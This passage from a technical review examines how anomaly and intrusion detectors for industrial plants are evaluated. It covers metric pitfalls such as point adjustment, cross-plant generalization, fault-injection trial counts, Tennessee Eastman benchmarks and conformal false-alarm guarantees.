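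| Invariant (learned logical rules) | 86% (182) | 43% (2) | 50% (12) | 100% (865) |
| Seq2SeqNN (neural forecaster) | 75% (36) | 64% (7) | 26% (14) | 14% (1) |
| TABOR (learned state machines) | 56% (27) | 57% (3) | 46% (4) | 14% (2) |
| PASAD (comparison with past patterns) | 44% (14) | 36% (3) | 16% (51) | 79% (32) |

Detectors trained on normal data can catch many attacks absent from their training data, but a good result on one plant does not reliably predict the result on another. The neural forecaster caught three quarters of the attacks on SWaT but only one in seven on BATADAL.

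Recall measured by time can differ widely from the share of attacks detected. On SWaT, PASAD flagged 71.5% of the time under attack but detected only 44% of the attacks. On WADI, GeCo flagged 32% of the time under attack but detected 79% of the attacks.

GeCo's lead may be overstated. Wolsing and colleagues set two of its alarm parameters separately for each dataset, and if the attacks influenced that choice, they were not strictly unseen. They also compared GeCo with reimplementations of the other detectors, which can perform worse than the originals. Invariant's own paper reported catching every attack on WADI, but the reimplementation caught only 43%. The cleanest evidence comes from a further trial on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, where GeCo trained on 5.5 hours of data with default settings and caught all five attacks without a false alarm, though five attacks is a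 small sample.

A set of hand-written rules based on expert knowledge did no better, catching 53% of the SWaT attacks with three false alarms. Writing such rules is also slow. Experts from Singapore's water agency worked for months without producing a full model of the testbed.

### Moving a detector to another plant

GeCo handled the chemical plant by learning from that plant's own normal data. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) found in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* that moving an already trained model is much harder. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on traffic from one network of industrial devices, then ran them unchanged on two others.

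On test data from the original network, all four models had an F1 of about 0.97. F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, a network of 104 devices, and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT, an industrial control testbed. Attacks make up 7.3% of the WUSTL-IIoT data, so a detector that flagged every record would have a precision of 7.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.136, which is higher than any of the four models scored. Flagging every record on Gotham would give an F1 of 0.19, and two of the four models did no better than that.

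The models had learned a pattern peculiar to the training data. The decision tree relied most on whether a record lacked a destination port, the number that identifies the program a message is meant for. The port was missing from 40.5% of attack records in the original network but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT. Hakim and colleagues had expected the models to misuse port numbers, so they had replaced the exact numbers with four broad groups, but the models then relied on the groups.

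Labelled examples from the new network helped some models. The decision tree's F1 on Gotham rose from 0.17 to 0.64 after it trained on 14,805 labelled Gotham records, but one of the neural networks never improved. A plant without a record of past attacks or faults has no such examples. The study changes the normal traffic, the attacks and the recording method together, so it can't show how much of the loss came from unfamiliar attacks.

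Normal behaviour can shift within a single plant too. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, simulated one control system with wired and wireless links. A good wireless channel behaved almost like a cable. On a disturbed channel, the average interval between packets on one link stayed at about 46 milliseconds, but its standard deviation rose from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. A monitor trained on the cable might raise an alarm when an interval differs from the average by more than four standard deviations, or 1.48 milliseconds. On the disturbed channel, that is only about one standard deviation, so if the intervals follow a normal distribution, about 31% of healthy packets would trigger the alarm. Operators who change a plant's links therefore have to consider retraining its monitors.

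### Point adjustment

Even when the faults are truly unseen, the scoring method can make a detector look far better than it is. The most notorious example is point adjustment, in which the scorer marks a whole anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags any point in it, and then calculates precision and recall point by point.

The reasoning behind point adjustment is sensible, since an operator needs only one alarm per fault. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports point-adjusted scores alongside others, on the grounds that one industrial fault often affects many consecutive readings. However, the adjustment increases the count of correct alarms without changing the count of false alarms.

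In a data set of 10,000 points with 12 anomalous segments of 100 points each, a detector that flags 5% of all points at random would flag about 60 of the 1,200 anomalous points and 440 of the 8,800 normal ones. Its precision would be 12%, its recall 5% and its F1 score 0.07.

Now apply point adjustment. The chance that all 100 points of a segment escape is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the random detector almost always hits every segment at least once. The 60 correct flags become about 1,193 and the 440 false ones remain 440:

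recall = 1,193 / 1,200 = 99.4%

precision = 1,193 / (1,193 + 440) = 73%

F1 is now 0.84, and longer segments inflate it further. If each segment lasts 1,000 points, flagging 0.5% of points at random gives an adjusted F1 of 0.98.

This happens with real data. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that random scores on SWaT achieve an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. Adjusted scores are still in use. *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares ten detectors on SWaT with and without the adjustment. One neural model flags 0.7% of the anomalous points and has an unadjusted F1 of 0.014, but its adjusted F1 is 0.842. A basic nearest-neighbour method, which scores a reading by its distance from the most similar normal readings, flags 65% of the anomalous points,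 and its adjusted F1 is almost the same, at 0.846.

One simple repair is a composite score that calculates recall from segments but precision from the original, unadjusted points. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends it when one warning per anomaly is enough. In the example above, the random detector's precision goes back to 12% and its F1 drops to 0.21. Another variant counts a segment as detected only if an alarm comes within its first few points. With a limit of ten points, random flagging catches 40% of the segments instead of 99%. This variant is closest to detection coverage.

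Other replacements also have weaknesses. Affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly in time. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), random scores on SWaT have an affiliation F1 of 69, higher than PCA's 62, although their plain F1 is only 8 and PCA's is 35.

### Thresholds and repeated runs

Many published F1 scores use whichever threshold gives the highest F1 on the test data. A plant can't choose its threshold this way because it has no labels for faults that have not happened yet. Choosing the threshold on the test data also means the test faults are used for tuning. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), on substation traffic, instead sets thresholds on separate validation data, then tests the finished models on a second dataset.

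Researchers can similarly inflate a score by training a model several times and reporting the best run. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) used 250 test series to measure how much this helps a detector with no skill, by checking how often random scores could reach 90% of the best real detector's result.

| Random runs to choose from | Affiliation F1 | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
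| 1 | 11% of series | 2% |
| 10 | 60% | 5% |
| 41 | 98% | 8% |

Even a lucky run of random alarms scores badly on the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. This is because the precision of random alarms stays close to the share of anomalous points, which was only 0.34% in a typical series here. Lyu recommends measures based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they made.

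The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. Lenz and colleagues compared several ways of sorting continuous readings into groups, such as low, medium and high, for a detector that needs them grouped. Using groups with equal numbers of readings gave the best accuracy (0.77, against 0.68 for clustering) and the best precision (0.71 against 0.24), but recall was 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.16 for clustering. With equal-count groups, the detector was usually right because it hardly ever raised an alarm and most of the data were normal.

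They also tried a large language model on SWaT, hoping to avoid setting parameters by hand, but had the opposite problem. Monitoring the whole plant needed more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory available, so they gave the model one part of the process at a time. It raised alarms almost constantly in every part but one. Coverage figures should be reported with false alarm rates, because a monitor that is always in alarm covers every attack but can't show operators when one is happening.

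### Simple detectors and weak benchmarks

Sophisticated models often don't clearly beat crude ones on benchmarks, which suggests that the scores are a poor measure of how well a model captures the plant's behaviour. SIMPLE, published in 2022, combines four basic checks. In the comparison by Wolsing and colleagues, its F1 on SWaT was 77.9, the same as the far more elaborate TABOR's.

More recent comparisons also find that simple linear methods can match neural networks. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) predicted each value from recent ones with ordinary linear regression, which matched or beat current neural detectors on a wide range of benchmarks. They also offer a theoretical reason. If a signal behaves like a stationary Gaussian process (random variation whose statistics stay the same over time), the best prediction from a fixed stretch of history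 is linear, so a neural network cannot improve on it. In *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026) compared PCA with a well-known neural model on data from 28 computer servers, with 100 runs for each machine. PCA performed comparably, and could do better without point adjustment. According to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), a PCA method also has the best results on TSB-AD, a large general benchmark.

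Neural detectors do sometimes outperform nearest neighbours. In *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, the best model has an unadjusted F1 of 87.3% on SWaT, nine points above the nearest-neighbour method. *CAAD* (2026) reports a much larger gap, with 95.2% for its own model and 21.7% for nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour score on SWaT is therefore 78% in one paper and 22% in the other, perhaps partly because *CAAD* used only 30 of the 51 channels. Comparing F1 scores across papers reveals more about the experimental set-ups than about the detectors.

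The datasets are another limitation. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, identified 83 industrial security datasets, only 15.7% of which came from real operations. None of the 18 earlier studies they drew on reported tests on a live stream of data, and fewer than half kept training and test data properly apart. Labels can also be inexact, because a plant may take a while to settle after an attack ends. Wolsing and colleagues therefore counted an alarm as false only if it was at least 60 seconds from any attack.

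Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, attributes much of this to researchers in each industry developing their own detectors, favouring complex methods with little justification, and rarely testing whether a method works elsewhere. *GeCos Replacing Experts* reports that the average paper uses 1.3 datasets and compares its detector with 0.5 others. Wolsing's remedy is a common data format that lets any detector run on any plant's data. The six-way comparison above depended on this format.

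### From omitted faults to unknown ones

If an engineer avoids these traps, fixes the threshold in advance and counts whole faults, low recall on an omitted fault is clear evidence of a weakness. High recall is harder to interpret because a similar fault may have stayed in the training data. Leaving out whole families of faults makes the test stricter. Training on one family at a time, as Kus and colleagues did, shows which faults the detector treats as similar. Their categories made sense to people but often predicted these similarities poorly.

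Generalizing from faults that an engineer left out on purpose to faults that nobody knows about is a much bigger step, because every omitted fault comes from a plant's records or an experimenter's imagination. The random forest would catch about 2% of the packets in an unknown pipeline attack that resembled the parameter-command attacks, and all of the packets in one that resembled the function-code attacks. Any average of the two rates depends on how often each kind of attack will occur, which cannot be determined from the dataset.

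The amount of data does not help much either. The recording has about 60,000 attack packets, but they fall into seven categories chosen by researchers, so the sample size for judging how well the detector catches unknown kinds is only seven. Confidence limits on a detection rate assume a random sample, and nobody can draw one from future attacks or faults. The engineer can report which categories the detector caught without having trained on them, which it missed, and how many false alarms it raised at the same threshold.

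## Injecting faults and counting the misses

Engineers who need more faults than a plant's records contain can cause them on purpose, which is called fault injection. They can inject as many faults as is practical, choosing them at random from a list. The share that the detector catches in time is then a statistical estimate of its detection coverage for the faults on that list.

### From a list of failures to a set of trials

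The list usually comes from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Like the list behind a diagnostic coverage figure, an FMEA gives the failure modes of each part, but it also gives their consequences. In the cooling-water pump, the bearing can wear, the seal can leak, the shaft can become misaligned, and the vibration sensor can drift, freeze or come loose. Each entry also needs a rough frequency, from maintenance records or published failure rates.

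*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) described the method for computers, but the method also suits plant monitors. Each trial pairs a fault with whatever the system is doing, and the tester should draw both at random, in proportion to how often they occur in service. One draw for the pump might be a seal leak of two litres a minute that starts 40 minutes into a run at half speed. The tester causes the leak, watches for a fixed time, and records whether and how soon the detector raises an alarm.

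Some injected faults have no effect during the trial, such as a jammed valve that never has to move, and no monitor could detect them. If 20 of 100 injected faults have no effect and the detector catches 72 of the other 80, its coverage is 90% of the faults that had an effect but 72% of all the faults injected. Testers therefore need to report which total they used.

Coverage also depends on how long the detector has to raise an alarm. Suppose it catches 60 of 100 faults within five minutes, 85 within half an hour and 92 by the end of a two-hour trial. If a fault leads to a failure after an hour and the operator needs half an hour's notice, the detector has half an hour to raise the alarm, so coverage is 85%. The eight faults it had not caught when the trial ended might have triggered an alarm later or never. Arlat and colleagues count such faults as misses, which makes the estimate of eventual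 coverage pessimistic.

### Recordings, simulators and real equipment

The easiest method is to alter recorded data. In *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026) add sensor dropouts, drifts and noise to recordings, then score detectors on whole events and on how early they respond. But an altered recording doesn't show how the system would respond to the fault. If a real temperature sensor starts to read 5 °C low, the controller adds heat and the true temperature rises. Subtracting 5 °C from the sensor's recorded values leaves the rest of the recording unchanged.

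A simulator reacts to an injected fault realistically only as far as its equations are right. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real controller to a simulated machine. *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis* (2026) describes such a test for a car, with nine types of single fault and 15 combinations in the signals for accelerator pedal position and engine speed. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) gives a typical list of sensor faults for such tests: wrong gain, offset, stuck value, delay, noise, lost packets, drift and spikes.

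The car's testers chose those two signals because faults in them strongly affect how the vehicle behaves. That is sensible for studying failures, but the measured coverage is probably higher than it would be for faults across the whole car, because faults with large effects tend to be easier to detect.

Injecting faults into real equipment is the most convincing way to test a detector, but also the slowest. Engineers can seed a defect, such as a damaged gear in a helicopter gearbox, but they can't do it thousands of times.

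### How many trials are enough

If the true coverage is c and the trials are independent draws from the fault population, the chance of catching all n faults is cⁿ. A detector with 95% coverage would catch 59 in a row with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and a worse detector would be even less likely to. So 59 catches out of 59 support a claim of at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence. In general, the number of trials without a miss must satisfy

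n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)

If the plan allows one miss, n must be large enough that

cⁿ + n(1 − c)cⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Coverage to support, at 95% confidence | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At one experiment a day, 299 trials take about ten months and 2,995 take more than eight years. Claims much above 99% therefore usually depend on simulation.

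The engineer has to fix the test plan in advance. Suppose an engineer plans 59 trials, sees one miss and adds 34 trials to reach 93. A detector with exactly 95% coverage would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time, so the confidence is 92.5%, not 95%. If the engineer retrains the detector after the miss, the count has to start again with new faults.

### Weighting the classes

Random draws waste effort when most faults are of one common, easy kind. Testers can instead inject a set number from each class of fault and weight the results by how common each class is in service, as Powell and colleagues proposed in 1995:

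coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Here w is a class's share of all faults and c is the share of that class that the detector catches. Suppose the classes make up 70%, 25% and 5% of faults, and the detector catches 99%, 90% and 20% of them. Coverage is

0.70 × 99% + 0.25 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 92.8%

The rarest class accounts for 4.0 of the 7.2 percentage points of misses, so an engineer should try to improve the detector on that class. A tester who injected equal numbers of faults from each class and didn't weight the results by how often each class occurs would report a detection rate of 69.7% instead of 92.8%.

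Sampling by class also gives a more precise estimate. With 100 trials in each class, the standard error of the 92.8% is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.5 for 300 faults drawn at random from the whole population. The standard error is a poor measure of uncertainty when a class has few or no misses. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) worked on better confidence limits for such samples in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*.

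However, more trials don't correct errors in the assumed share of faults in each class. If the hardest class is really 10% of faults and the easiest 65%, coverage is 88.9%.

The list may also be incomplete. If 10% of real faults are missing from it and are counted as undetected, coverage drops to 0.9 × 92.8% = 83.5%. Even a detector that caught every listed fault would cover only 90%. To estimate the missing share, a plant could compare an old FMEA with the faults that occurred after it. If 12 of the next 120 faults were of kinds not in the FMEA, 10% would be a reasonable starting estimate, provided that the plant has not changed much and that staff noticed the unlisted faults.

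### The Tennessee Eastman process

Much of the research on injected faults in chemical plants uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It models a plant with a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. The usual version has 52 variables, made up of 41 measurements and 11 valve positions or flow settings. Its 20 standard faults include sudden changes in feed or cooling water, random variation, a slow drift in the reaction, sticking valves, and five whose nature the designers did not disclose.

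In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset with 500 simulated runs of each fault. Each run lasts 48 hours, and the fault starts after eight hours. They trained a type of autoencoder neural network on 400 fault-free runs. The mean AUROC over the 20 faults was 0.77, ranging from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.93.

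The same group compared five simpler detectors in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026). The best was a set of linear regressions, each predicting one variable from all the others. The table shows some of the results, but the two studies use different measures, so the AUROC column can't be compared directly with the other two columns.

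| Fault | Neural network (AUROC) | Linear regressions (accuracy) | PCA variant (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: step in reactor cooling-water temperature | 0.52 | 99.7% | 85.4% |
| 5: step in condenser cooling-water temperature | 0.63 | 99.7% | 16.4% |
| 13: slow drift in the reaction | 0.92 | 93.3% | 79.1% |
| 19: undisclosed | 0.80 | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| 3: step in feed temperature | 0.50 | left out | left out |
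| 9: random variation in feed temperature | 0.54 | left out | left out |
| 15: sticking condenser valve | 0.52 | left out | left out |

The network rarely detects Fault 4, which the regressions detect easily, probably because the network's software subtracts the average from each two-and-a-half-hour window of readings. When the cooling water warms up, the controller increases the water's flow and keeps it at the higher level. In any window that starts after this change, subtracting the average removes the increase.

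Researchers widely regard faults 3, 9 and 15 as undetectable and routinely leave them out of comparisons, which tailors the set of faults to the detectors. If all 20 faults were equally common, a detector that caught every fault except these three would score 100% on the shortened list and 85% on the full one. Even on the shortened list, the regressions' accuracy was between 65% and 70% for five of the 17 faults, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 80% to 100%.

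The 20 faults also influenced the neural network's design, so they were not strictly unseen. Before training, the researchers removed 17 variables that did little to tell the faults apart. These included the compressor's power and its recycle valve, so the network could detect a compressor fault outside the 20 only through its effect on the remaining variables.

The dataset has 10,000 faulty runs, but they cover only 20 faults, and runs of the same fault are much alike. If a detector caught every run, the formula for independent trials would support 99.97% coverage with each run counted as a trial, but only 86% with each fault counted as one. Even the 86% assumes that the 20 faults are a random sample of everything that can go wrong in a plant.

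### Injection in real plants

*Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) describes 119 experiments on a laboratory distillation column, some fault-free and some with deliberate faults. The team changed the settings of heaters, pumps and valves, added noise or drift to sensor signals, and put foaming agents or nitrogen into the column. Most faults lasted between two and 20 minutes, and most faulty runs have a matching fault-free run, which helps separate the fault's effects from ordinary variation. In one run, a cooling-water fault left the heated vessel dry and the team had to shut the plant down, which shows why few plant owners would allow hundreds of such trials.

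The group had got excellent results with deep-learning detectors on Tennessee Eastman data, but the same methods did very poorly in preliminary tests on the real column.

They also recorded when each fault began and when its effects became visible. In one example, a valve began to restrict the vacuum line at 14:55:05, and an expert marked the readings as abnormal from 14:55:31. Measuring detection delay from the second time would understate it by 26 seconds. Some faults never became visible in the sensor data, so a tester who counts only visible anomalies will leave these misses out of the coverage figure.

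Larger comparisons also find a gap between detectors' scores on simulated and real plants. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors on data from two processes in a pilot plant. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the Tennessee Eastman simulation, and no detector was consistently best.

Those comparisons change both the faults and the plant. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) applied the same disturbance recipes to Tennessee Eastman data and to recordings from a real test loop cooled by liquid sodium, scaling each disturbance to the sensor's normal range. Blakely designed them to represent attacks, but several resemble faults. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 0.1% of samples, or about three a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds.

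When a sensor drifted and occasionally dropped out, the best neural detector flagged every affected sample in the simulation but only 10% on the real sodium loop, while the best classical method flagged all of them in both. When the fault was an artificial oscillation in the flow, the best classical method fell from 100% in the simulation to 6% on the real loop. The two plants differ in many ways, so these drops may not be due to simulation itself. Still, an engineer who relied on the simulated results would have greatly overestimated how well the best neural detector caught drift and the best classical method caught oscillation on the real loop.

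### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Faults that are easy to inject tend to be sudden and reversible, because a tester can change a setting and change it back. *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies* cites a survey covering five decades that found plugging and coking (a build-up of carbon deposits) to be the most common problems in distillation towers. A 20-minute change to a heater setting poorly represents deposits that build up slowly.

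One dataset, from a continuous distillation plant, labels deliberate and naturally occurring anomalies separately, so testers can use it to check whether injected faults are too easy to detect. If a detector caught 95% of the deliberate anomalies and 60% of the natural ones, the tester would know that the injected faults were too easy. The labels for natural anomalies are also biased, because people found those anomalies by looking at the data and could have missed subtle ones.

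Injected faults are better evidence when the fault's physical mechanism is simple. A sensor offset added in software is close to a real calibration error, as long as the controller also receives the altered signal. For wear, corrosion and deposits, a tester needs either worn parts from service or a simulation compared with such parts.

### Very high reliability

Suppose a tester solved all these problems and could draw realistic faults at random. Very high coverage would still be out of reach by testing alone, for a reason that Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out for software. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor had no prior opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

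t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Civil aircraft requirements allow fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. To have an even chance of running that long without a failure, the program would first have to run for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, without one.

Prior evidence can shorten the test, but not by much unless it is very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000, so they essentially have to believe the system will achieve that before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process, a record of similar products or a formal proof could justify such a belief.

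Many plant monitors need only 90% or 99% coverage, which takes tens or hundreds of trials to demonstrate. For these monitors, knowing which faults to inject is harder than running enough trials.

Assessors who have some prior evidence can use conservative Bayesian inference, which *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains. Bayesian inference normally requires a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. In the conservative version, the assessor supplies only the beliefs that the evidence supports and takes the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

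For example, suppose experience with similar pumps justifies a 50% belief that a detector misses at most 1% of faults. To test a claim of 95% coverage, the worst prior puts the other 50% on a miss rate just above 5%. After n trials without a miss, confidence in the claim is

0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ)

Confidence is 92% after 59 trials and reaches 95% after 72. If the evidence justifies only a 10% prior belief, reaching 95% takes 125 trials. Without any prior belief, no number of trials is enough.

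The calculation above assumes that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when they may not be and the evidence is weak, more successes can lower a conservative assessor's confidence. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the trials are independent and coverage is 99%. The engineer assigns the other 5% to the possibility that coverage is only 80% and the trials are in effect copies of one another, so that they all succeed or all fail.

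The chance of 299 straight successes is 5% if the trials are independent, but if they are copies it is 80%, however many trials there are. The engineer's belief in the good detector therefore falls from 95% to 93% after 59 successes and to 54% after 299. Assessors don't always have to assume independence, since *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative limits from stated degrees of belief that the tests are correlated. Those beliefs also need evidence, and the best way to get it is to vary the pumps, operating conditions and fault sizes between trials.

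## What statistical guarantees say about unseen faults

Fault injection measures coverage only for the faults on a list. Some statistical methods guarantee an error rate without a list, and engineers can add them to almost any detector. However, the best-known method limits false alarms, not missed faults. Guaranteeing a limit on missed faults always requires some assumption about the faults.

### Conformal anomaly detection

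In conformal anomaly detection, the engineer sets aside some healthy data that the model did not train on, called calibration data, and compares each new anomaly score with the scores of those data. The comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration scores. Suppose the engineer sets aside 999 healthy minutes for the cooling-water pump, and three of them score 5.5 or more. A new minute with a score of 5.5 then has a p-value of 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The monitor raises an alarm if the engineer set the limit at 1%, but not if the limit is 0.1%.

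If the new minute is healthy and comes from the same conditions as the calibration minutes, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among all 1,000 scores. It has one chance in 1,000 of ranking first, so the chance of a p-value of 0.1% or lower is at most 0.1%. This holds for any model and any distribution of scores. With fewer than 999 calibration scores, the p-value could never fall to 0.1%, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

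This argument does not involve faults. Suppose a detector ignores the pump and gives each minute a random score. With the false alarm rate limited to 0.1%, it flags 0.1% of healthy minutes, as guaranteed, but also only 0.1% of faulty ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, points out that the guarantee is a property of the calibration procedure, not the detector.

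A low limit on the false-alarm rate can still allow many false alarms. A monitor that takes a reading every second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so a limit of 0.1% permits about 86 false alarms a day. To allow only one a day on average, the engineer needs a limit of 1 in 86,400, which requires at least 86,399 calibration readings. The lower limit also raises the alarm threshold, so the monitor will miss more faults.

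The 0.1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 999 independent calibration readings, about one monitor in 20 would have a true false alarm rate above 0.3%, or 259 false alarms a day, because its calibration data happened to include no high scores. With 9,999 readings, about one in 20 would have a rate above 0.16%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, developed p-values that hold for the particular calibration set in use. Their technique also gives a confidence limit on the false alarm rate of any detector at every threshold.

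### Exchangeability

The ranking argument requires the new reading and the calibration readings to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Plant data are rarely exchangeable, because the vibration at 10:01 resembles the vibration at 10:00, the load follows the shift pattern, cooling water warms up in summer and bearings wear.

For example, suppose healthy scores follow a normal distribution and the engineer calibrates the 0.1% limit in winter. If warmer water raises healthy scores by one standard deviation in summer, 1.8% of healthy readings will exceed the threshold, causing nearly 1,600 false alarms a day.

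One way to handle drift in healthy data is to give some calibration scores more weight than others, as *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) does. If recent scores count for more, the threshold can adjust to seasonal changes. But a bearing that wears out over six months raises the scores about as gradually as a change of season does, so the threshold would rise with them. Adapting to drift therefore risks hiding slow faults, and the false alarm guarantee does not measure that risk.

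*Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Koutsoukos) combines the p-values of several readings, mainly for driving systems. A simplified version starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each reading. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. Three readings in a row with p-values of 0.01 raise it from 1 to 125, which is strong evidence of a change.

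When readings are correlated in time, however, such a total can keep growing during healthy operation. Koutsoukos therefore uses only a short sliding window of recent readings. If the sensor takes readings much faster than the system changes, readings within the window differ mostly by random noise and are roughly exchangeable. This assumption seems reasonable for a camera taking 20 images a second. But the window may not be exchangeable with calibration data from months earlier, and Koutsoukos acknowledges that the p-values in the window may be neither independent nor evenly spread.

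Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, applied the conformal method to plants. They were concerned that frequent false alarms can overwhelm operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns. Their autoencoder combines convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, with a recurrent part that tracks sequences. Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold, which they adjust over time to cope with drift. The basic method has a guaranteed false alarm rate, but there is only empirical evidence that the adjustment keeps the rate under control as conditions change. They also tested how well the detector finds accidental anomalies and attacks in a public dataset, but those results do not guarantee that it will detect other faults.

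### Mixed data with a known share of faults

A method needs some information about faults to guarantee a detection rate. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed that the faults do not have to be labelled. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects in which a sample includes some species the classifier has never seen. Biologists may not know which insects belong to these species but can often estimate their share of the sample.

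The method needs a clean set of data without faults and a mixed set in which a known share α of the readings are faulty. Healthy readings in the mixed set should exceed the alarm threshold as often as clean ones do, so any excess must come from the faults:

share of faults above threshold = (share of mixed data above − (1 − α) × share of clean data above) / α

Suppose that 5% of the mixed readings are faulty, and that 1% of the clean readings and 5.5% of the mixed readings exceed the threshold. Healthy readings make up 95% of the mixed set, so healthy readings above the threshold account for 0.95 × 1% = 0.95% of the set. The other 5.5% − 0.95% = 4.55% must be faulty. The detector therefore flags 4.55/5 = 91% of the faulty readings, and this calculation doesn't require knowing which readings are faulty. To reach a target detection rate such as 95%, the algorithm chooses the highest threshold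 at which the estimated rate meets the target. A poor detector can also meet the target, but only with a low threshold and many false alarms.

Because the formula divides by a small number, it magnifies every error. With 1,000 independent readings in each set, the standard error of the 91% is about 16 percentage points. The theorem that Liu and colleagues prove requires

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

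readings in each set, where ε is the permitted shortfall in the detection rate and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a fault share of 5%, a shortfall of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, n is about 1.3 million. At one reading a minute, that takes two and a half years. With a fault share of 1%, n is about 35 million.

In simulations, the method needed less data than the theorem requires. With a target of 98% and a share of 5%, the detector caught an average of 82.6% of the anomalies with 100 readings in each set and 96.5% with 10,000. On six standard datasets with a target of 95%, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. At one reading a second, even 3.6% would mean about 3,100 false alarms a day.

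The engineer also has to know the share of faults. In the example, someone who assumed 4.7% instead of 5% would calculate a detection rate of 97%. Overestimating the share is safer, because the algorithm then sets a lower threshold, but it can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated the share by one percentage point or less, the false alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 percentage points. They did not find a way to calculate a share that is certain to be high enough, and few plants could supply one from experience.

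Healthy readings must also exceed the threshold at the same rate in both sets. If 2% of the healthy readings in the mixed set exceeded it, perhaps because the engineer recorded that set in summer, the true detection rate would be (5.5 − 1.9)/5 = 72%, not 91%.

The main limitation is that future faults must come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. Faults can become more or less frequent overall, as long as the kinds of fault and their proportions stay the same. If the mixed set contains worn bearings and leaking seals, the 91% applies to that combination and not to a cracked shaft. The faults in the mixed set don't count as unseen, since they helped to set the threshold. Liu and colleagues say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose something new.

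### Guarantees for a specified change

Some guarantees set an upper bound on the time to an alarm or the chance of a missed detection for any change that meets a stated mathematical condition. Two recent examples concern attacks on sensor readings, but the same mathematics applies to faulty sensors.

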